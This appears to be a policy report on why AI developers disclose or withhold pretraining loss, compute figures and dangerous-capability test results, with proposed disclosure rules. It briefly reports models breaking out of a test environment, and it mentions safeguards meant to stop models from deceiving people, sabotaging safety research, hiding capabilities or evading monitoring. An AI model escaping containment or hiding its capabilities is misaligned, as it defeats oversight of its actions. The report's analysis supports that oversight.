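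Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's research could lower its loss by 0.05 every year, but technical problems keep two years of improvements out of its models. When the company fixes those problems, its loss drops by 0.10 within months. On a chart, the loss curve bends sharply even though the research never sped up, and it flattens again once the company has used up the backlog.

That explanation seems at least as good as a sudden acceleration caused by AI doing the research, but it applies only to OpenAI. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under backslashN's post, thinks Anthropic's curve also shows signs of better pretraining methods that became available in 2026. He guesses that these methods have about the same effect as tripling the compute. If he is right, a backlog at OpenAI can't be the full explanation.

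Other measures of capability didn't speed up similarly. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note of 5 December about why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two capability indexes, including Epoch's, did not. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional text they produce while working on a task. It calls this a hypothesis, and the note had less review than its usual reports. Until the question is settled, the sevenfold figure describes only one company's pretraining, not AI progress in general.

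### What outsiders had guessed about Anthropic's compute

Before December, outsiders could only estimate how much compute Anthropic used. Nesov had guessed that its Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times California's threshold of 10^26. After the company's statement, he thought that versions 4.5 to 4.8 had probably taken fewer than 10^26.

His estimate shows how an informed guess can go wrong. The models use only some of their weights for each token, and he had assumed 650 billion active weights and 120 training tokens per active weight, or 78 trillion tokens in all. At six operations per active weight per token, that comes to 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thinks 450 billion active weights and 60 tokens per active weight are more likely, which gives 27 trillion tokens and about 0.7 × 10^26 operations. Neither correction is larger than a factor of two, but together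 they cut the estimate to about a quarter.

Kaplan says that public estimates of Anthropic's compute have typically been too high. If he is right, readers were wrong on average while Anthropic published no compute total, which doesn't happen in the disclosure-cost model. Readers seem to have missed how efficient the company's training had become.

Anthropic could have corrected the estimates months earlier and shown that many of its models were below California's line, but it had a good commercial reason not to. If competitors learn that a leading model needed less than 10^26 operations, they also learn that better methods exist and are worth looking for. Silence about compute was therefore poor evidence that a model was over a line, as the theory of disclosure costs predicts.

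The statement covers "most" of the models released in 2026 without naming them. Nesov points out that the largest ones, such as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could have used more compute than the stated figure, and thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The statement doesn't give a total for any single model, so outsiders still can't be certain which models California's law covers.

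Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about how much the news matters for international agreements. backslashN worried about Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their training methods while inspectors watched every computing cluster large enough to use them. If dangerous models need less compute than people thought, smaller, uninspected clusters could be enough to train one. Nesov replied that the risk depends on when the dangerous abilities appear. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the new methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26.

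### The argument over loss as a limit

Pachocki argues for loss because tests of specific tasks go out of date within months, as models learn to pass nearly all of them, while loss has remained the same measure for years. A METR employee posting as Tenobrus, speaking personally, wasn't sure loss was the right measure but thought it was much better than compute alone. A loss limit would catch efficiency gains, at least in pretraining, that a compute limit would miss.

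KIberblick says Pachocki named several weaknesses himself. Besides the problems with comparing companies and measuring later training, loss doesn't correspond to any particular task, and nobody knows how low it can go. Some text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. On OpenAI's test text, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than half of the remaining avoidable loss if the floor were 0.65, but only 13% if it were 0.30. Developers wouldn't know the floor when they set the limit.

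Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, conclude that a loss limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing development. They also think companies could game it. For example, they say a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so have a high loss, but it would be just as useful for research. No developer would use that exact trick, but one could train a model on less of the kind of text the test contained.

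Kaplan mainly worries that a loss limit would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. According to Faisal, Kaplan would prefer to combine a capability score taken after all training, checks on whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants external auditors working inside the companies to verify the figures.

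Kaplan's objection is convincing against a limit based on loss alone, because o3 and GPT-4.5 show how such a limit can stop the weaker model and allow the stronger one. It is less convincing against Pachocki's proposal of a limit based on loss "and other measurements". The two could probably agree on a combined measure, though a capability score brings back the problem of weak elicitation.

### Why they published

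Anthropic's publication resembles unraveling set off by a competitor. After OpenAI published, people publicly pointed out that Anthropic hadn't, and within twelve days it did. The change was striking because Anthropic had redacted so much of METR's evidence a month earlier, though it is not publicly known whether those redactions included the loss figures.

But unraveling works best when firms report on a common scale that readers can check, and these curves are neither comparable nor checkable. A developer whose loss had stalled could look for a test text on which it seemed to improve. Unraveling also doesn't explain why OpenAI went first. OpenAI did at least have good news by then. In 2025 the same chart would have shown about two and a half years of little progress in pretraining, but in November 2026 Raschka welcomed it as evidence that pretraining wasn't reaching a plateau. OpenAI had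 been improving since early 2026, however, so good news alone doesn't explain why it waited until November.

The timing makes more sense if the companies were trying to shape coming rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, connected the disclosure to the White House Accords, in which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards. Each company also released the figures that best supported its own proposal. OpenAI wanted limits based partly on loss and showed abilities improving as loss fell. Anthropic thought loss was a poor measure and showed abilities improving while loss stayed the same. Anthropic's compute statement also supported the lower compute threshold it had wanted since June, because a threshold of 10^26 misses most of its models.

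In Suijs and Wielhouwer's model, firms disclose just enough to prevent a rule, but OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for limits and arguing about which kind. The charts don't show whether either company was sincere, because a company worried about the pace of AI would publish the same ones as a company that wanted a rule to suit its own products. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, which suggests that its worry was at least partly real.

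A third explanation is that the figures had become less useful to competitors, as in the version of the disclosure-cost model where the cost falls over time. This could apply to the training loss of GPT-3.5, a four-year-old model, but it doesn't explain why both companies included unreleased models, whose figures are the most useful to competitors. The explanation fits the compute statement better, since that statement covered only released models and gave a ceiling instead of exact totals, but McCandlish still described sharing it as costly.

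Overall, the wish to influence rules seems to be the main reason for both disclosures, and pressure from OpenAI probably explains why Anthropic published its curve when it did. Two companies are too few to be confident about this. The explanations make different predictions about the developers that haven't published:

| Main reason for publishing | Google | Meta and xAI | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
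| Pressure from a competitor | Publishes soon if its loss has fallen quickly | Publish if their curves look good; otherwise readers suspect that pretraining has stalled | Same as Meta and xAI |
| Influence on coming rules | Publishes with a proposal of its own | Publish little, or only figures that count against limits | Publish little, because they have less say in American rules |
| Facts lose value to competitors | Publishes figures for old models, whatever others do | Same | Same |

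The prediction that Meta and xAI would resist limits is based on their reactions to the European code of practice, which Meta refused to sign and xAI accepted only in part. Either company could view American rules differently.

By 6 December no developer other than Anthropic seems to have followed OpenAI. That is weak evidence against unraveling, because only two weeks had passed and Anthropic took twelve days. Google has also said that its compute figures could help competitors work out its methods, and it may think the same about its loss figures. If Google still hasn't published after several months, despite having some of the strongest models, pressure from competitors will look like a poor explanation of why developers publish.

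Silence from Chinese developers is harder to interpret because many of them let anyone download their models. If a developer also releases the version from before reinforcement learning, outsiders can run it on any text and calculate the loss. They can't compare the result with OpenAI's curve, though, because only OpenAI has the test text. OpenAI could run the downloadable models on that text and publish the results, which would give readers the first direct comparison between its models and its Chinese competitors'.

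## Capability tests that are skipped, weakened or published late

OpenAI and Anthropic already had the loss and compute figures they published in late 2026, because developers record both during training. But results on dangerous capabilities exist only if someone runs the tests. The developer decides which tests to run and how hard to push the model, so unlike a firm in Dye's model, it can choose to stay ignorant. It also decides when to publish the results.

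### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

In 1985, the economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite studied the simplest case, in which a test is free and outsiders can't see whether a firm has run it. If the firm may hide the result, it has good reason to test, since it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Outsiders know this, so they assume that a silent firm tested and did badly. That assumption pushes firms to disclose their results, a process called unraveling.

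If the law makes a firm publish whatever its tests find, outsiders can infer that a silent firm hasn't tested, and they assume its product is average. The firm then gains nothing on average by testing, because the possible good results are balanced by the possible bad ones. It may therefore skip the tests, which leaves outsiders knowing less than they would have without the law.

Most tests cost money, so less testing can be better. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who are free to stay silent spend too much on gathering information. They pay for tests in the hope of a better price, even when the result wouldn't help anyone use the product better. In that model, a duty to disclose reduces this overspending.

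In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) found that requiring firms to disclose risks can leave consumers worse off overall than letting firms hide bad results. In their model, each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product causes, and fewer firms do so when they have to publish the answer. Consumers then miss the good news that the extra tests would have brought. The problem disappears if firms must compensate every victim, because consumers then stop caring about the risk. But no AI developer could compensate every victim of a catastrophe, so liability can't solve the problem for the worst risks.

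Firms often suspect what a test will show. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) gives the example of an owner who has lived in a house for ten years and suspects that there is water under the foundations. A surveyor could find out, but if the law makes the owner show buyers the report, the owner may prefer not to hire one and let buyers assume the house is average. Owners of drier houses hire surveyors to set themselves apart, even when the survey is a waste of money.

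AI developers are usually in the suspicious owner's position, because they try out early versions of a model before the formal tests. A test for dangerous capabilities is also most useful when it finds them, because the model then needs safeguards. In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, a duty to disclose is still better, because buyers can't repair a fault they haven't been told about. The duty can do worse when the seller could make the repair before the sale. This is closer to the AI case, where the developer adds the safeguards itself, so a test can reduce the danger even if the result stays private.

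### A developer near its own threshold

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its new model exceeds its capability threshold for biological weapons. A thorough test costs $2 million. A result below the threshold would reassure customers and officials, which is worth $10 million to the developer. A result above it would bring safeguards, delays and closer supervision that cost $30 million.

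| What the rules say | Expected gain from testing | Expected gain from not testing | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad result can stay private and has no consequences | $4 million | 0 | Test |
| A bad result brings safeguards and supervision | −$8 million | 0 | Don't test |
| The same costs apply unless a test rules out the danger | −$8 million | −$30 million | Test |

Under the middle rule, the developer would test only if it thought the chance of a bad result was below 20%, so the developers with the most reason to worry would skip the test. That would change if customers and officials were so wary of untested models that skipping the test cost the developer more than $8 million.

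The last rule also gets the developer to test, but the developer will prefer a weaker test if officials accept it. Suppose a weaker test costs the same but misses half of the models above the threshold. The chance of a bad result falls from 40% to 20%, and the expected gain from testing rises from −$8 million to zero.

### Choosing a test that is easy to pass

DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study firms that choose their own test in secret. Any test may fail to produce a usable result, so a firm that does badly can claim it got no usable result. One of their examples is a doctoral student who submits a paper to a journal before looking for a job. If the journal rejects the paper, the student doesn't mention the rejection, and employers can't tell whether the journal has replied yet.

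A firm can raise its expected value by secretly taking an easier test than outsiders expect. Suppose product safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each test gives a usable result 75% of the time. If outsiders expect firms to use a pass mark of 0.5, they value a silent firm at 0.35. Lowering the pass mark to one third raises the firm's chance of passing from 37.5% to 50%. Outsiders value a pass on the easier test at 0.67 instead of 0.75, but the firm's expected value still rises from 0.500 to 0.508.

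Other firms have the same incentive, so the pass mark settles at one third. A higher mark, about 0.58, would bring outsiders' estimates closest to the truth. DeMarzo and colleagues therefore conclude that a regulator can make results more informative by setting a minimum standard.

Regulators may find it hard to write a good testing requirement. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers must test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but not how poisonous the smoke is. An official specifying a test for a new AI model would know even less about the product.

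More encouragingly, the model predicts that firms prefer accurate tests to noisy ones, and that firms privately expecting good news choose harder tests to stand out. It therefore doesn't explain why a developer would test half-heartedly. But it assumes that a published result shows exactly which test the firm took, and readers often can't tell much from a published AI score about how hard the developer tried.

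### How far elicitation can move a score

Most tests of AI agents limit how many tokens an agent can use on a task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how much this part of elicitation matters by raising the limit, and reported the results in *More compute, more capability* (2026).

A model's time horizon measures its ability as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes 80% of the time. For the best models on cybersecurity tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

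A developer with a capability threshold of 8 hours could test such a model with the lower limit, report a time horizon of 2 hours and stay below the threshold without publishing a false number.

A low token limit cuts off the hardest tasks first, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. In one simulated attack on a computer network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a limit below 30 million tokens.

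Newer models also gain more from a higher token limit. Over the past year, the time horizon of the best models grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer could keep the same limit for years and defend it as a consistent way to compare models, while reporting a shrinking share of what its models can do.

More tokens don't always raise scores. On a test of health questions, every model stopped improving within the usual token limit. AISI advises checking whether the score was still rising when the test stopped, because if it was, the score is only a lower bound.

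A higher token limit costs more, but probably not enough to explain why a large developer would avoid it. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost up to $25,000 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt and up to $500,000 with a limit of 50 million. A university might struggle to pay $500,000, but a frontier developer could easily afford it. Some tasks need far more than 50 million tokens, though, and studies in which people attempt laboratory work with a model's help are slower and more expensive.

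Developers' safety frameworks leave them a lot of room to skip, weaken or delay capability tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Many aspects of the frameworks were missing or too vague. If a framework doesn't say how much effort the developer will put into a test, the developer can make little effort without violating the framework.

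### Safeguards when a developer can't rule out the danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, without establishing that the model needed them. The threshold for requiring them was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic scientific education.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the decision. The company had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold, but had noticed some improvement on related tests, so it decided then to protect its next, most advanced model in advance. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of those tests, and some outside testers said its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not yet determined whether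 the model had crossed the threshold, and observed that this takes longer to determine as models get closer to it.

Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Anthropic's policy at the time required the higher level of safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company hadn't yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Like the last rule in the table, this keeps a developer from avoiding safeguards by not knowing whether its model has reached the threshold.

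The safeguards were a burden for Anthropic. It added programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers, which use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests. It also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. But the company said it wanted practice with these measures before it had to rely on them, so it had a reason to adopt them early whatever the tests showed.

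A precautionary decision of this kind protects the public from a possible danger without establishing whether the danger is real. Outsiders learned that Opus 4 was near or above the threshold, but not whether it had crossed it. Anthropic still had some reason to find out, because it said it would keep testing and might relax the safeguards.

OpenAI made a similar decision in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

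GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on a test of breaking into web applications, only slightly above the 87% scored by its predecessor, which OpenAI hadn't treated as High. OpenAI ran only 34 of the test's 40 tasks because of technical problems. It disclosed this and other weaknesses, such as simulated networks that had no defenders to notice an attack. These disclosures suggest that OpenAI wasn't trying to make its results look conclusive.

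### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI was less cautious about whether the same model could work independently for long periods, and this led the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, to accuse it in February of breaking SB 53. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity capability, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). These safeguards are supposed to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

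OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, and that the extra safeguards applied only if the model could also act independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability in indirect tests, and that its own experts agreed, but that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the ability was absent, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led rankings for completing tasks independently.

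OpenAI therefore used two standards for one model. It added cybersecurity safeguards because it couldn't rule out a dangerous ability, but it left out safeguards against the model acting independently because it hadn't found a dangerous ability there. The second standard gives developers an incentive to run weak tests, since they don't have to add safeguards for an ability their tests miss. That doesn't show that OpenAI made its tests weak on purpose. The state attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

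### Late and missing reports

Before SB 53, a developer could release a model and publish its test results whenever it liked. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, in what Google described as an experimental release, and published its first model card (Google's name for a system card) about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

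Both explanations are plausible. Three weeks is a short delay, and OpenAI published a system card that same month for o3, a more capable model, so the missing card would probably have added little about the most dangerous capabilities of OpenAI's models. But each company defined the category it relied on, and outsiders had no test results to check whether "experimental" or "not frontier" was a fair description.

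A late report is better than none. Bar-Gill and Porat analyse a rule that requires sellers to disclose what they know, but only after the sale. This rule gives sellers more reason to investigate than a duty to disclose beforehand, and the buyer can still repair a fault. Similarly, a model card published three weeks late can still warn users, but it can't influence the decision to release the model.

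In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 again, this time by leaving out assessments. OpenAI had published a new framework in May to meet the law's requirements. It covers four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and sets out three tiers for rating severity. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published no tier ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

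OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. It pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had published test results and rated Astra "Critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control. That gap is hard to overlook because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the company some grounds to defend the missing assessments for loss of control and harmful manipulation. It says OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Work on harmful manipulation is at an even earlier stage. The assessments may therefore be missing because OpenAI didn't yet have tests it trusted.

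A wish to avoid testing can't explain the missing tiers for cyberattacks. The definition of Tier 2 uses nearly the same words as the "High" level in the older framework, so OpenAI could have given GPT-5.3-Codex's successors a tier without running another test. It had also published an alarming cybersecurity rating for Astra, so it had nothing to gain by hiding the tier. The omission looks more like poor paperwork, or a disagreement about what the law requires, than an attempt to stay ignorant. The missing loss-of-control assessment is more troubling because readers have no equivalent result to consult.

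No court has ruled on either accusation. In a November lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion, the California Attorney General makes the related allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain its models.

### Telling avoidance from ordinary delay

Developers have good reasons for some missing results. Researchers are still working out how to test for loss of control, and a test that worked on last year's models may be too easy for this year's. A difficult assessment can also take longer than the few months between model releases. Time pressure is a weaker reason than the lack of a suitable test, because the developer usually sets the deadline, although a competitor's launch can put pressure on the schedule.

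Deliberate ignorance should leave a different pattern:

| Evidence | Costs, immature methods or deadlines | Deliberate ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests are missing | The newest and most expensive, whatever early results suggested | Those where early results looked worrying |
| Effort compared with the tests used in advertising | Similar | Much lower |
| A free offer from a competent outside tester | The developer usually accepts | The developer finds reasons to refuse |
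| After a duty to publish takes effect | Testing continues much as before | Testing falls, mostly for models near a threshold |

The most practical comparison is probably between a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities and the tests it uses in advertising, because both involve the same company and model. If a developer allows 50 million tokens per task on the coding test in its launch announcement but 2.5 million on a hacking test, it can't blame the cost of tokens for the lower limit. Outsiders could make this comparison if developers published the limits they used. It works less well for biology, where a thorough test may need laboratory staff, unlike the tests used in advertising.

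A refusal of free testing is harder to interpret, because the developer may worry that the tester will leak the model's secrets or learn how to misuse it. Anthropic, for example, withheld details of the weapons scenarios it considered most important to avoid encouraging anyone to try them. The refusal would be more suspicious if the developer gave the same tester access for other purposes.

Late results could be worse than on-time results even if developers aren't delaying bad news. Anthropic's experience suggests that tests take longer for models near a threshold, which are also the models with the most worrying results. Knowing when a developer started its tests would help distinguish between these explanations. A developer that started early and was still testing at release was probably having trouble reaching an answer, while one that waited until after release to start may not have wanted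 an answer.

Internal records would be the best evidence of which tests are missing. A dated test plan, early results and the messages that followed could show whether a developer dropped a test because the equipment failed or because a trial run had gone badly. Readers of a system card can't see these records, though evaluators embedded in the company could.

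## Disclosure rules matched to each cause of silence

Developers keep quiet about capabilities for several reasons, so no single disclosure rule will address them all. A duty to publish every test result doesn't cover tests that developers never ran, and it may lead them to run fewer. Confidential filing keeps a figure from competitors, but also from the public. A rule that addresses one cause of silence also gives developers a new reason to look for ways around that rule.

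### Figures that competitors could use

If a developer withholds its training compute figure because competitors would learn from it, a regulator can remove most of that risk by taking the figure in confidence, as the European Union does. Gigler's model suggests that a developer can easily understate a figure it reports in private, so officials need a way to check figures and a penalty for false ones.

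Publishing after a delay would also inform the public. In the disclosure-cost model, a firm publishes once the cost of disclosure has fallen far enough, but a rule can set the date instead. Suppose a compute figure loses half its value to competitors every four months and half its value to the public every year. After one year, competitors would gain an eighth of what they would have at launch, while the public would still get half the benefit. After three years, the public would get only an eighth, so a long delay would remove most of the reason to publish.

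Warnings about dangerous abilities lose their usefulness quickly. If a model is good at breaking into computers, a hospital needs to know that while people are using the model. Developers should therefore publish the conclusion of a danger test when they release the model, even if they publish the details later.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar approach for models that a company uses itself. The developer would tell auditors and regulators at once how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell everyone else after a short delay. It would publish summaries of how it divides its compute and give the exact figures only to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. The paper adds that competitors who see a company shift a lot of compute to internal research may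 speed up their own research. That is a reason to keep some figures confidential even when the company is willing to publish them.

A developer could respond to a one-year disclosure deadline by postponing the event that starts it. If the year runs from public release, a company that keeps its model in-house never has to publish, so the year should start when pretraining ends or when staff first use the model. Developers could also claim that ordinary facts are trade secrets. Some companies that redacted contracts turned out to be hiding bad news, so officials should check a sample of these claims and let each one expire after a set time.

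### Tests that may not exist

A developer that stays silent benefits from doubt about whether it ran a test. A regulator can easily remove that doubt by requiring developers to list the tests they ran and the ones they skipped, even without the results. Developers with bad results could then no longer pass as developers that hadn't run the test.

But a list alone rewards developers for not testing, because readers will treat an untested model as average. So for the few abilities that could cause a catastrophe, the rule has to require the test and specify the effort, including the number of tokens and attempts per task and the tools the model gets. In AISI's tests, changing only the token limit produced a sevenfold difference in time horizon.

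Officials could avoid much of that detail by requiring developers to put at least as much effort into testing for danger as they put into tests for advertising. This standard would rise without new legislation as developers worked harder to get impressive scores. A developer could get around it by putting less effort into both kinds of test, but its product would then look worse to customers.

If each thorough test costs up to $500,000, as estimated earlier, five tests every quarter would cost up to $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million a year, but it would ruin a start-up earning $5 million. Laboratory studies with human participants would add to the cost.

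Developers might also train their models to do well on the required tests and ignore everything else. Any fixed list of tests will also go out of date. Charnock and colleagues recommend two public tests of AI research skill, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but note that the best models may soon score near the maximum on both. A regulator would need the power to replace tests every year and to keep some of them secret.

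A developer that skips a test would have to explain why. "No reliable test exists" is a fair answer for some risks, such as loss of control, and officials can compare it with what other developers say. If four developers ran a test that a fifth calls immature, the fifth would have to justify that judgment.

### Developers just below a line

If only developers above a compute threshold have to report to a regulator, the regulator learns nothing about those that stopped just below the threshold. Requiring a one-page report from every large developer, above or below the threshold, would fix this. Failing to report would then be a violation, and a developer could hide that it had crossed the threshold only by filing a false report.

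The filing should give the planned and final compute for the developer's largest model. If that model was distilled from a larger one, the filing should also give the larger model's compute, where the developer knows it. A developer that planned 1.1 × 10^26 operations and stopped at 0.95 × 10^26 would have to report both numbers. It may have stopped for a good reason, such as a failed run, and it would have no further duties, but officials would know which developers to ask about stopping early. The regulator could publish only ranges to keep the exact figures from competitors.

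A disclosure rule still has to define which developers are large enough to file. Compute is a poor measure because developers may be managing that figure. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that uses spending instead, covering any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Some companies would land just below that threshold too, but few would cut spending to avoid a one-page filing.

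The heavier duties can then rise in steps. Suppose each 1% cut from a planned training run costs a developer $1 million in lost sales, and crossing a single line brings duties costing $12 million. Any developer whose plans are less than 12% over the line gains by cutting back to it. If the same duties are split across four well-separated lines that each add $3 million, only developers less than 3% over one of the lines gain by cutting back.

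If developers are spread evenly, just as many will cut in the second case, since four bands of 3% are as wide as one band of 12%. But the average cut falls from 6% to 1.5%. A developer just under the top line still has the duties from the three lines below it, so officials lose much less when it avoids the last step. In practice, some developers probably wouldn't bother to redesign a training run to save $3 million.

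### Models between releases

Developers publish most of what they disclose about a model when they release it, though their staff may have been using it for months. A deadline tied to release also makes safety staff finish their reports when the company is in the greatest hurry to launch.

Charnock and colleagues want developers to report test scores for their internal models every 90 days or whenever they make a major update, whichever comes first. They focus on models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code or producing training data, and they include models that customers can also use. Their list of disclosures covers more than scores:

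- how long the models work without a person steering them;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews;
- whether anyone has tried to get a model past its monitoring, and how;
- roughly how many employees can use each model, and which uses the company forbids.

California already requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of internal use, but developers choose which assessments to make. A fixed list of questions would remove that choice.

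The schedule and the update rule each cover a gap in the other. With a schedule alone, a company could start using a new model the day after a report and say nothing about it for almost three months. A company bound only by the update rule could decide that no update was major. Officials could limit that discretion by defining a major update in advance, for example as any new model that takes over more than a tenth of the company's internal use.

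Some of this information is embarrassing as well as commercially useful. A company may not want to admit, for example, that its models work for days without supervision. Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries can't stop a regulator from finding a practice alarming, but argue that developers benefit from discovering problems before they grow. That argument holds for problems the company doesn't know about, but is less persuasive when managers already know about a problem and would rather not discuss it.

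### Encryption weaknesses that the companies didn't publish

All these rules assume that somebody should eventually learn the withheld fact. A dispute in December 2026 shows when a developer can have a good reason to keep such a fact from the public.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with an AI model. One seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other works against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

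Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI also separately found weaknesses in cryptography that does protect the internet. This time the companies told the US government and published nothing. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that their conversations with the government began in the summer and stayed secret for months. He says the companies, and to a lesser extent Google, thought they plausibly could break encryption with enough compute but had not done so.

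Cook (2026), an outside observer, noted in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* on 28 November that cryptography was conspicuously missing from the areas of mathematics where AI had recently produced published proofs. He took this as some evidence that the laboratories were holding results back, but he had doubts because breaking a code takes a new idea, while many of the famous proofs had confirmed things mathematicians already believed. He reached no firm conclusion, which suggests that even an expert who notices a suspicious silence may not be able to tell what caused it.

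Four days later, the NSA, the US code-breaking agency, and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three offices saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) and said they were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the findings.

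This silence is easier to defend than most others in this report. The government knew, so the companies weren't using secrecy to escape oversight. The method could help an attacker, and owners of the affected systems can't replace them in a week. The secrecy also has a natural end, since a replacement exists and both companies expect to finish moving their own systems to it in the first half of 2027.

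A reader who learns that a model scored 5 on a hacking test doesn't learn how to hack. The reasons for withholding an attack method therefore don't justify withholding a danger score, and a developer that cites security should have to say which of the two it is protecting.

The case for withholding the names of the affected algorithms is weaker. Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that neither the companies nor NIST, the agency responsible for civilian standards, named any, so the public had to guess. One expert inferred from the NSA's guidance that the weakness was probably in a common type of elliptic curve, and another said a reliable source had told him much the same. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in value. Soghoian fears that frightened organizations will break important systems by upgrading in a rush. Officially naming the algorithms would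 have helped attackers focus their search, but the guesses may have done that anyway, without giving defenders reliable information.

Accounts of the government's own role also conflict. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. They said the agency was considering security clearances for researchers and a "first look" at important findings. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to make these decisions. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) reported on 8 December that the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause.

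*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports care over when to disclose a discovery that threatens systems in use, but opposes slowing the research, since nobody can keep mathematical discoveries within one country or a few companies. This seems right, because delaying publication gives defenders time, but pausing research does so only if no adversary finds the same weakness.

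The NSA is also an awkward agency to hold such a secret alone, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them and could benefit from a weakness that stays unfixed. Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government and wants outside cryptographers to get briefings that they are allowed to discuss. A general rule could allow a developer to withhold a dangerous method if it tells the people who can fix the problem, a second agency without an interest in secrecy agrees, and someone has to renew the decision every few months.

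### Who checks what developers report

Most of these rules depend on truthful filings. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* tells the state's Department of Technology what to aim for when it recommends new definitions of a covered developer. Developers should be able to tell early whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. No obvious measure does well on all three:

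| Measure | Can a developer tell before training? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, roughly | Fairly | Only by estimating |
| Capability scores | No | No | Yes, once they can use the model |
| Pretraining loss | Only as a forecast | Fairly | Not without the test text and the model |
| Last year's revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company publishes audited accounts |

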